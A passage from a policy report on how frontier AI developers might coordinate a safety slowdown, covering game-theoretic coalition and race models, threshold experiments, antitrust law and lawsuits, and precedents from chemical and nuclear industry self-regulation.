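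The coalition stays small because a developer remains a member only if its departure would end the agreement. Larger gains from cooperation don't make the coalition larger. If each developer's restraint gave everyone 4 instead of 2, full membership would be worth 27 to each developer, but the coalition would shrink to two because two members would be enough to make restraint worthwhile. If each developer's restraint gave everyone only 0.7, restraint would be worthwhile only if all eight joined, so they all would, and each would gain just 0.6. A long list of members may therefore mean that the restraint the agreement requires is of little value.

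The developers could require all eight signatures, using the minimum-participation clause described earlier. But if one refused, the other seven would each lose 9 by abandoning the agreement, so the eighth might not believe they would abandon it. Barrett found that repeating the game doesn't solve the problem if the punishments have to survive renegotiation. In both a one-off model and a repeated one, agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource. It helps that only a few companies develop frontier models. If the example had three developers instead of eight, all three would join.

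### Why more labs make a faster race

The number of developers doesn't affect how much each gains by racing in the example, but it does in Gan's model, where labs share a hazard and compete for a prize. Two labs put 11 percent of their compute into capability research and face a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. Three labs put in 50 percent and face a 75 percent chance. Four or five put in 95 percent, the most the model allows, and face an 81 percent chance. With each additional lab, every lab counts a smaller share of the hazard as its own and has one more rival to take the prize from.

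These figures are based on the assumptions that each new lab brings its own compute and that the industry's total hazard at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each lab instead adds a fixed hazard of its own, labs don't necessarily race harder as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations for up to five labs.

One of three labs can achieve little alone. Gan compares the effect of one lab's restraint with that of a common rule that holds all three to the same research share:

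| Research share of the restrained lab | Rivals' research share in response | Risk if one lab restrains itself | Risk if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

The single lab achieves 27 to 30 percent of the reduction that the common rule would bring. Its rivals slow down somewhat, because each now has a better chance of winning the prize and so has more to lose in a disaster. With a smaller prize, a little restraint by one lab would make the others speed up.

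Gan's payoff formula also implies the following figures, although the paper doesn't report them. A lab that cuts its research share to 0.06 percent has about a 1 percent chance of winning the prize. Despite the lower risk, it ends up about a fifth worse off than in an all-out race, while each rival's payoff roughly doubles.

As shown earlier, the same formula implies that a lab has reason to keep racing at 50 percent while the other two follow the common rule. Those two would still get about 0.54 each, slightly more than the 0.48 they would get in an all-out race. The racing lab could do even better by slowing down, because a lab that far ahead gains little from extra speed. The stable coalition is therefore two labs out of three. The same is true when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, though the differences are smaller. So two leading companies could have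 reason to make an agreement without a third, but the third would take the lead.

### A threshold that everyone can see

In the eight-developer example, each developer's restraint removes the same amount of risk. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) shows that cooperation becomes much easier if disaster strikes at a known threshold and would cost far more than avoiding it.

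Barrett illustrates this with a game from an earlier experiment. Six players have €40 each, and unless they pay a total of €120 into a common fund, each has a 90 percent chance of losing whatever it has left. Suppose a treaty asks each player for €20. If one player drops out, the other five can pay in a total of €84 and leave the last €36 to the outsider. The outsider can then expect to keep €4 whether it pays the €36 or risks the loss, compared with €20 under the treaty. No player therefore wants to drop out, and the treaty enforces itself, provided the five can commit to paying no more than €84.

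When players know the threshold for disaster, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination problem like the stag hunt, and a treaty only has to settle who does what. When they don't know it, contributing a little less makes disaster only slightly more likely, and each player is tempted to leave the last and most expensive part to someone else.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this on 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips for the group at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. Every member lost €15 unless the group bought at least 150 chips, an average of 15 each. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding.

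When the threshold was fixed at 150, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. The other two failed because one member in each bought far fewer chips than promised. When the threshold stayed at 150 but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, all twenty groups failed, whether or not they knew the size of the loss. These groups proposed higher targets than the others, about 167 chips on average, but bought fewer than 80.

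How much uncertainty can cooperation survive? A student who buys one expensive chip fewer saves €0.95 after losing the €0.05 that the chip would have returned. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range of *w* chips, this raises the chance of losing €15 by 1/*w*. When everyone else is doing their part, buying the chip is therefore worthwhile only if

15/*w* ≥ 0.95, or *w* ≤ 15.8.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, compared ranges on both sides of this limit, with ten groups for each:

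| Threshold | Width of range | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | None | 18% |

The theory correctly predicts where the dividing line falls, although six of the ten groups just inside it still ran some risk. The results in the first and last rows match those of the earlier experiment so closely that they may come from the same groups.

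Better information can help even when it arrives late. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 240 people play in groups of six over ten rounds. Some groups knew that they had to pay in $120. The others knew only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240, and some of these received a warning halfway through that narrowed the range. If the threshold had turned out to be $120, the proportion of groups reaching it would have been:

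- 90 percent of those that knew the threshold from the start
- 30 percent of those that never learned more
- 40 percent of those told halfway that it lay between $84 and $156
- 70 percent of those told halfway that it lay between $108 and $132.

With only ten groups of each kind, the difference between 30 and 70 percent is not statistically significant, but the narrow warning clearly raised the amounts people paid in. Even then, only two of the ten groups reached the $132 that would have made them safe.

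Nobody knows what level of AI capability would make a disaster possible, let alone to within 10 percent. Anthropic often couldn't tell whether its models had crossed thresholds it had defined itself. If the experiments are any guide, a shared fear of disaster will produce ambitious statements and pledges that many developers don't keep. The experiments also suggest that research into where the danger begins would help cooperation more than research into how bad a disaster would be, at least after everyone agrees it would be very bad.

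Students playing for a few euros are in a very different position from companies with billions at stake, and the danger from AI may rise gradually instead of at a threshold. But developers could set a threshold for penalties without waiting for scientists to find one for danger. They could agree on a limit to the size of training runs and post bonds that they lose if they exceed it.

### Could developers stop without an agreement?

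An agreement is unnecessary if each developer would rather stop regardless of what its rivals do. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that fear of losing control of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all economically important work) could give states this preference. The first section described the four outcomes in this preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute.

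In the model, two states each choose to race or pause. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 1 − *W*, and losing control costs both states *C*. A winner that raced loses control with probability 1 − *s*, which Roussel and colleagues set at 15 percent. The less certain the outcome of the race is for a given gap in capability, the larger σ is. For a state that would win with probability *P* if both made the same choice, pausing is the better reply to a rival that pauses when

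*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − e⁻ʰ) × (1 − *P*) − 1, where *h* = (1 − *s*)/σ.

It is the better reply to a rival that races when

*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (eʰ − 1) × (1 − *P*) − 1.

For two equal states, these formulas give the following thresholds:

| | *C* needed to pause if the rival pauses | *C* needed to pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (*W* = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
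| More uncertain race (*W* = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller advantage for the winner (*W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

If the winner takes all and the race is fairly predictable, a state will stop alone only if losing control is at least 8.9 times as bad as winning is good. If the ratio is between 1.6 and 8.9, the state will stop only if it trusts its rival to stop too. A state that is ahead will stop with less fear of losing control than one that is behind, because it gains less from extra speed.

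The argument is sound for states that fear extinction, but weaker for companies. In Gan's calibration, the prize is worth three times the rest of a lab's business, so a disaster that destroyed the business would correspond to a *C* of a third. With a *C* that low, a company would race in every row of the table. Its executives may care about more than the company's value, but they also answer to investors.

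In these formulas, a state that pauses can still win. In the first row, it has an 18 percent chance of beating a racing rival, and its safe victory would prevent the rival's dangerous one. A developer that actually stopped could not win, so it would not prevent a dangerous victory by a rival that carried on.

Roussel and colleagues point to expert statements, opinion polls and new government institutes as signs that the perceived harm of losing control is rising. These signs are only weak evidence that anyone is about to stop. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and their companies kept racing. Roussel and colleagues also expect a voluntary halt to be less likely with more than two players.

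### Who is outside

Some outsiders will be companies that could sign but prefer not to. A developer just behind the frontier has the most to gain from staying out, because it can take the lead while the members slow down. Other outsiders may not exist yet. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and staff who disliked a slowdown could likewise start another company. An agreement should therefore include rules for when a new developer reaches the frontier, instead of only listing today's companies.

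Open-weight developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a model, run it and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the weights. In October 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by about three months on average. That estimate is more than a year old, and the gap may have changed. If it is still about right and the frontier stopped advancing, open-weight developers would catch up within a few months at their current pace. They might well slow down too, because they learn partly from the leaders. Once they caught up, the members' restraint would no longer keep dangerous capabilities from the public.

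Foreign rivals may be beyond the reach of both the agreement and the members' governments. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers how much notice a state should give before it withdraws from a treaty because an outsider is catching up. Finke assumes, based on another estimate, that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so Finke recommends four months' notice, which would let signatories respond before the outsider draws ahead.

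A company agreement needs a similar exit, since companies will hesitate to sign if they might have to let a foreign rival overtake them. But an exit can also become an excuse, as Anthropic's widening exceptions to its pause pledge showed. An independent evaluator should decide whether an outsider has come close enough for members to speed up. The agreement could also raise its speed limit in steps, so that one rival's progress wouldn't end it at once.

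### Rewarding members and excluding outsiders

In the example with eight developers, a developer that joins a working agreement loses a net 3, however many have already joined, because it loses 5 through restraint and gains only 2 in return. A benefit worth more than 3 to each member, or a penalty of more than 3 for each outsider, would therefore make full membership stable.

States have used such penalties successfully. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries that stay outside it. Barrett and Dannenberg explain that if a country loses more from these restrictions than it gains by free riding, it will want to join as long as it expects others to do so. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus modelled a group of countries that cut emissions and charge a tariff on imports from everyone else. Without penalties, the only stable coalitions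 in his model made minimal cuts, but small tariffs were enough to sustain a large coalition that cut emissions deeply.

Companies can't charge tariffs, so they would have to share something valuable with members only. They could share information about attacks on their systems, which becomes more useful as more companies contribute. Suppose each member gains 0.8 from every other member's information. A developer that joins three others then gains 2.4, which is less than 3, so it still stays out. One that joins four others gains 3.2, so it joins. An agreement that starts with three members would therefore stay at three, while one that starts with five would grow to eight. Setting the minimum number of signatures at five would prevent the agreement from stalling.

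Withholding security information is risky, however, because an outsider that hasn't heard how agents escape from test environments may cause the disaster that members want to prevent. Members should publish these warnings and reserve for themselves benefits that don't affect the shared hazard, such as licences or discounts on testing. Security information would also attract some outsiders less than others. An open-weight developer, for example, has little use for advice on preventing model theft because it already publishes its weights.

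Access to compute is worth far more, and an outsider with less compute also develops more slowly. If chip suppliers and cloud companies sold large amounts of compute only to developers that accepted the agreement's inspections, most developers would have to accept them. But suppliers would lose sales, and each would be tempted to serve the customers that the others turned away. Some suppliers, such as Google, also develop frontier models and could use the rule to deny compute to a competitor. Excluding rivals in this way carries the greatest antitrust risk. At the least, any developer should be able to join on the same terms as the founders, and an independent body should decide who has met them.

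Exclusion works best against companies that depend on the members or their suppliers. A foreign developer with its own chips and customers would lose little, so only governments could put much pressure on it. Member companies could still delay foreign rivals by protecting their own models and methods from theft, so slowing down would put them at less of a disadvantage.

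## Antitrust law on agreements between rivals

A cartel is an agreement among competing firms to raise prices or restrict what they sell. Its members face the same prisoner's dilemma as A and B, so a cartel, like a pacing agreement, has to watch its members and punish those that cheat. Customers gain when a cartel collapses, which is why antitrust law tries to keep the firms competing. The collapse of a pacing agreement may also get customers better models sooner, but it exposes the public to a greater risk of disaster. American antitrust law gives a lot of weight to the customers' gain and very little to that risk.

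Strong enforcement can count against an agreement. In 1941, the US Supreme Court ruled on a boycott by a guild of dress and textile makers, whose members refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. The guild audited its members' books, ran tribunals to decide what was a copy and fined members that broke the rules. The guild argued that it was only trying to stop wrongful copying. The Court still found the boycott illegal, and it also objected to the private tribunals.

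### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints, which they identify in two ways.

Some agreements between competitors are illegal per se, meaning a court condemns them without asking why the firms made them or what effect they had. Price fixing, bid rigging, dividing up customers and, ordinarily, limiting output fall into this category. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The defendants can then show that it has a competitive benefit, such as a better product. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefit.

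A pacing agreement looks like a limit on output, because competitors agree to develop or release less than they otherwise would. Holland & Knight warns that a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement that a court considers a naked restraint, which is one with no purpose except to limit competition. But limits on output are not always illegal per se. In a 1984 case about televised college football, the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason because teams can't compete in a sport without agreeing on some things, though it still ruled against the NCAA. AI developers would have a harder time making that argument, since each can build and sell a model without its rivals' help.

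Even under the rule of reason, safety may not be a valid defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead doubts that courts would accept that competition is too dangerous for one industry, but suggests they might be more lenient about catastrophic risks that fall mostly on people outside the market.

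The developers' best argument would therefore be that the agreement improves the product. If customers want reliable models but can't judge reliability themselves, a common test improves what they buy. Preventing a catastrophe is a far better reason for an agreement, but it would probably be a weaker argument in court.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only if there is an agreement. A developer can slow down alone, and a rival that sees this can decide to slow down too, without any agreement between them. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), courts dismiss complaints based on such parallel behaviour unless they also allege facts that suggest an agreement.

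An agreement doesn't have to be in writing. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter of demands, which named all eight. Each could see that the plan would work only if the others joined, and they went along with it. The Supreme Court held that joining a plan after such an invitation was enough for a conspiracy, even if the distributors had never discussed it with each other.

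### How five designs compare

| Design | Is there an agreement between rivals? | Likely treatment | What adds to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared testing standard | Yes | Rule of reason | Using it to delay releases or exclude rivals |
| Common auditor | Not directly, but a court might infer one | Uncertain | One company's failed test stops another's work |
| Mutual pause | Yes | Possibly illegal per se | The absence of any joint project besides the pause |
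| Published conditional pledge | Not by itself | Lawful under Section 1 until rivals accept it | Precise terms addressed to named rivals |
| Pause required by law | No | Lawful | A side deal that goes further than the law |

A shared testing standard carries the least antitrust risk of the designs that involve direct cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that fear of regulators may explain that limit. The risk grows when the standard also restricts what a company may do next. Holland & Knight describes checkpoints under which a model with a certain hacking ability would need specific alignment certificates before further development or release. Developers that agreed to such checkpoints would be agreeing on conditions for holding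 back a product.

Companies have also abused safety standards to keep out competitors. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential electrical code. The Supreme Court ruled that the largest of these makers was not immune from antitrust liability. A standard that only the richest AI labs could afford to meet would invite suspicion of the same abuse, especially if those labs had written it.

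When developers each sign a separate contract with a common auditor, they promise each other nothing. Felstead considers this more defensible than a direct pact, but notes that one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products. Lawyers call coordination between rivals through a shared partner a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. An auditor that reports only whether each developer has met its own published commitments should be fairly safe, but one that passes release dates or product plans between competitors would not be. This risk limits what an auditor can include in the prompt breach reports recommended earlier, though it can report a breach without revealing what the developer plans to release.

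A mutual pause carries the most risk. Felstead notes that the commitments, notification, verification and penalties that make a pause work also prove that an agreement exists. Leaving these terms out would not solve the problem, because a vague pact to stop is still an agreement. The developers would do better to agree on something other than a pause. Holland & Knight contrasts a promise to slow down collectively with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second is much easier to defend, provided that there is no private understanding about the timetables. OpenAI's assist clause could also amount to an agreement between rivals. Felstead argues that a promise to stop competing with a rival may be unilateral, but that the rival would have to consent to OpenAI's assistance.

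A published conditional pledge is not an agreement until someone accepts it. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares federal antitrust enforcement with the Department of Justice, can act against an invitation to collude even if nobody accepts. In 2004, the chief executive of Valassis, which printed advertising inserts for newspapers, told investors on a public call that the company would raise its prices and stop competing for its only rival's customers, but would resume the price war if the rival didn't do the same. The FTC brought a case, which Valassis settled in 2006.

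Anthropic's statement that it expected to slow down if others verifiably did so has the same conditional form. An FTC case seems unlikely, because the statement concerns safety instead of price and gives no date or amount. This vagueness is the statement's best legal protection, but it also makes the statement nearly useless to rivals. In the two-part offer described earlier, the unconditional delay is lawful, but the rivals' signatures that trigger the second delay would create the agreement needed for a Section 1 violation.

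A pause required by law avoids the antitrust problem, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy. Companies can also lobby for such a law together. The Supreme Court has held since 1961 that antitrust law doesn't forbid joint petitions to the government, even when the petitioners want less competition. Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The bill would permit emergency stops but would not limit the pace of development, so developers who wanted to slow down together before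 an emergency would still be subject to Section 1.

### The protection that already exists

Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA), courts must judge qualifying joint research by the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government of their venture also limit their liability to the actual damage rather than triple that amount. For a product with ten million subscribers each paying $240 a year, a year's slowdown that reduced the value of their subscriptions by 5 percent would cause $120 million in actual damage. Without the Act, the members would owe $360 million, and the subscribers could collect all of it from any one of them.

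Joint safety testing could qualify for the Act's protection, but Felstead points out that the Act excludes agreements that restrict output. It would therefore protect the research that developers do during a slowdown but not the slowdown itself. A 2004 amendment gave similar protection to organizations that develop standards, though not to the companies that take part in them.

Developers can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. Either would reassure a company's lawyers, but neither binds private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. A letter covers only the conduct that the companies describe in their request, so they would need to settle the details first.

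In December 2024, the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had described "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to do harm. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal. By June 2026, the agencies had opened a joint inquiry into new guidance, and several submissions asked for protection for AI safety work. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that the Justice Department is considering an update.

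One possible model is the 2014 statement on cybersecurity, in which the agencies said that competitors could usually share technical information about threats. Congress added an explicit antitrust exemption for such sharing in 2015. A similar statement on AI could cover information about agents escaping from a test environment or a new way around a model's safeguards. But the 2014 statement worked because warnings about threats reveal little about a company's prices, output or plans. As Mondaq notes, the statement doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the speed of development or the timing of releases.

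### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company, also known as xAI) in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they argue that on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed the essay within hours, the companies agreed to slow down, and that slower progress makes subscriptions less valuable. They also cite the July statement signed by employees of AI companies as a sign that the coordination began earlier.

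The plaintiffs object to what they call the "shortcut" of collective restraint. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own or, according to Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Google made 'illegal' agreement on AI slowdown*, to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They argue that competition leads to responsibility and genuine progress. In a prisoner's dilemma, competition doesn't lead to responsibility, but after *Professional Engineers* the companies can't easily use this as a defence.

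The alleged agreement is the weakest part of the case. The executives' public replies contained no speed limit, date or penalty, and Altman's only firm promise concerned evaluators. The plaintiffs could rely on *Interstate Circuit* and treat the essay as an invitation, but they would then need evidence that the others took part in the plan. OpenAI paused some of its training, but according to Holland & Knight it did so in the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack, which gave the company its own reason to pause. Anthropic's later delay of at least six weeks is also consistent with a unilateral decision. The July statement adds little evidence of an agreement because it was a request for government action.

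The plaintiffs would also have to prove harm by showing which better models they would have had by now without the alleged agreement, and how much those models would have been worth to them. Their best hope may be discovery, when companies must hand over internal documents, because private talks about speed would be much more damaging than public posts.

In late October, the plaintiffs opposed SpaceXAI's attempt to leave the joint case and invoke arbitration (Koenig 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In the latest reported ruling, in mid-November, the judge refused to let the company separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling was procedural and is weak evidence of whether the four companies broke the law. In a different case, a California federal judge dismissed ChatGPT users'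 antitrust claim against Microsoft over OpenAI's use of its cloud computing (Law360, *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*). That claim didn't involve an agreement to slow down, so its dismissal is little help in predicting the outcome of the slowdown case.

Even a weak lawsuit can deter cooperation. Felstead argues that a company's chief lawyer will worry about years of litigation, triple damages and further suits by states and other customers, whatever the verdict.

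### Do developers need an exemption?

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate or at least allow talks between the companies, and to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety rules but did not need to wait for "an antitrust exemption or legislation" to begin (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*).

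These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Altman was talking about giving the public confidence in OpenAI's safety work, which a company can do with its own evaluators, while Amodei also wanted competitors to agree to limit how fast they progress. Altman is right that evaluators and most joint testing need no antitrust exemption, but an agreement to limit speed probably does, as Amodei says.

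Current and former antitrust officials have mostly sided with Altman. Ferguson said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from competition. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, thinks existing laws against dangerous products are enough. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, says that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, has offered to meet with any frontier lab that has a concrete concern. Mondaq reports all four remarks, none of which establishes that a mutual slowdown would be lawful. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also argues that existing law leaves more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests.

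Other critics doubt the companies' motives. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse. The theory gives them some support, since a freeze preserves the leader's position and a self-enforcing agreement serves its members rather than the public. The companies may also have asked for more in private than Amodei did in public. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown.

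Some senators were already trying to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). It was still an open question whether there should be one on 17 November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published the views of a panel of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance or prompt review letters. One feared that Congress would write rules that technology soon made obsolete. Another pointed out that industries have long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. The panel was small and its members were unnamed, but their answers were similar to the officials'.

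Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) found it unclear what the Democrats' AI legislation would look like. Members of both parties support mandatory safety rules for frontier developers, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes it uncertain whether any law will pass.

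Felstead's proposal seems the best available. Congress would amend the NCRPA to allow limits on output that demonstrably reduce a specific danger, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability, under a public, temporary and reviewable process. This answers much of the worry that safety agreements would protect the leading companies from competition, because those companies could not use the amendment for an indefinite freeze. The amendment would also not cover the general slowdown that Amodei wants, because that responds to the pace of progress as a whole rather than to a specific danger.

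### European competition law

A pacing agreement could also break European law, even if American authorities tolerated it. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition, and its examples include agreements to limit technical development. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. AI developers could argue that their case is different because the carmakers held back a technology that would have helped the public, but they couldn't claim that the law covers only prices. Article 101 does allow agreements that promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit and restrict competition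 no more than necessary. A 2023 regulation, which Felstead cites, exempts some joint research in advance, but not if the partners also agree to limit output. Developers would have to prove that a slowdown met Article 101's conditions, without any assurance from the Commission that it did.

### How legal risk changes the choice of mechanism

Suppose that losing an antitrust case would lower each developer's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma by 10, and that a mutual pause has a probability *x* of leading to such a loss. The pause is then worth 6 − 10*x* to each developer. If *x* is above 30 percent, that is less than the 3 each would get from racing. Suppose also that a looser arrangement of separate evaluators and voluntary delays would achieve half the gain from a full pause with no legal risk. It would be worth 4.5, so the developers should prefer it to a pause once *x* exceeds 15 percent.

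That comparison assumes the looser arrangement would hold. In a stag hunt it could, because one developer can slow down first and let an evaluator confirm it, and the other can then follow. This would be lawful parallel conduct if the companies really did decide separately, but they couldn't talk privately, which would be the easiest way to settle on a speed.

Developers in a prisoner's dilemma also need a penalty for racing, such as bonds or cancelled licences, and any such penalty would help a plaintiff prove an agreement. Excluding outsiders from chips or licences adds to the risk because it looks like a boycott. The developers could ask the Justice Department to review a narrow arrangement before they sign it. Bonds that protect an evaluator's access to the company would be much easier to defend than bonds that enforce a speed limit on development. The companies would do better to lobby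 together for a law that sets the speed limit. Antitrust law allows joint lobbying, and the new law would also bind American rivals that refused to sign.

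## What voluntary safety agreements have achieved

Rivals can make a safety agreement easier to defend in court by leaving out penalties. The American chemical industry did this in 1989, partly because of antitrust law, and researchers have since measured how its members' pollution changed.

### A pledge without penalties

In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with an unfavourable view of the chemical industry rose from 40 percent in 1980 to 58 percent in 1990. Polls showed that people didn't distinguish between companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant, so careful companies suffered for the accidents of careless ones. In response, the Chemical Manufacturers Association launched the Responsible Care programme and made it a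 condition of membership. Its roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output.

Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices. The codes described what a company should do but set no required results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying an amount, and a company could satisfy it by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress once a year, and nobody outside the company had to check the assessment. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

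Scholars disagreed about whether this could work. Optimists thought that embarrassment in front of other chief executives, new professional norms and the exchange of good methods would improve behaviour. Sceptics warned that heavy polluters might join to hide among cleaner companies (adverse selection), and that members might sign up and then not do the work (moral hazard). King and Lenox add that a common standard can make it harder for outsiders to tell good companies from bad ones.

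King and Lenox tested these predictions with the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register in which US plants must by law report their emissions of listed chemicals, whether or not their owners belong to the association. They weighted the emissions by toxicity, adjusted for each plant's size and line of business, and tracked members and non-members from 1987 to 1996. Members improved more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole was getting cleaner, but Lenox attributed this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Lenox and Nash (2003) also found signs of adverse selection, since Responsible Care attracted a disproportionate share of heavy polluters.

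Members might have improved more slowly for reasons unrelated to the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to allow for this by comparing members' plants with statistically similar plants belonging to non-members. They found that taking part raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent, but in a companion study they found that it greatly reduced accidents. This could be because an explosion is expensive for the plant's owner, who therefore gains from learning how to prevent one, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. If AI follows the same pattern, voluntary agreements will do more to prevent failures that harm the developer than to reduce risks it can pass on to others.

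By 2002, 13 years after the launch, the industry had tightened the programme by replacing the codes with a new management system and introducing mandatory security rules with third-party verification. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King writes that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping to improve Responsible Care. He argues that effective programmes need impartial checks, as well as pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

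### Inspections with consequences

The US nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for around two weeks to watch how staff run and maintain it. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. It doesn't publish the grades, but it shows them to the chief executives of all the member companies at a closed meeting. An executive whose plant has done badly therefore has to face the other executives, whose businesses that plant puts at risk.

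An accident at one nuclear plant can harm all the others. Germany decided to close all its reactors after the 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan, although no German plant had failed. In the United States, if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's insurance, federal law requires the owner of every large reactor to contribute. The maximum contribution is more than $150 million per reactor.

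Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own together, considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums, so the owner of a badly run plant pays more for insurance even if the plant never has an accident. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, who works for INPO, names this insurer among the organizations that help the industry improve.

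The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can also shut a plant down. King and Lenox write that INPO had twice shown its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which then inspected the plant itself and in one case ordered a shutdown. INPO has also pressured executives. In 1987, the NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that control-room staff slept on duty. INPO sent the owner's board a severe criticism of the company's management, and the chief executive and the president soon left.

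INPO is not independent of the companies it inspects. According to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, twelve of its fourteen directors were chief executives of member utilities and the other two were presidents. It also makes mistakes. Both INPO and the NRC failed to notice that acid was eating through the lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and when workers found the damage in 2002, the acid had gone almost all the way through.

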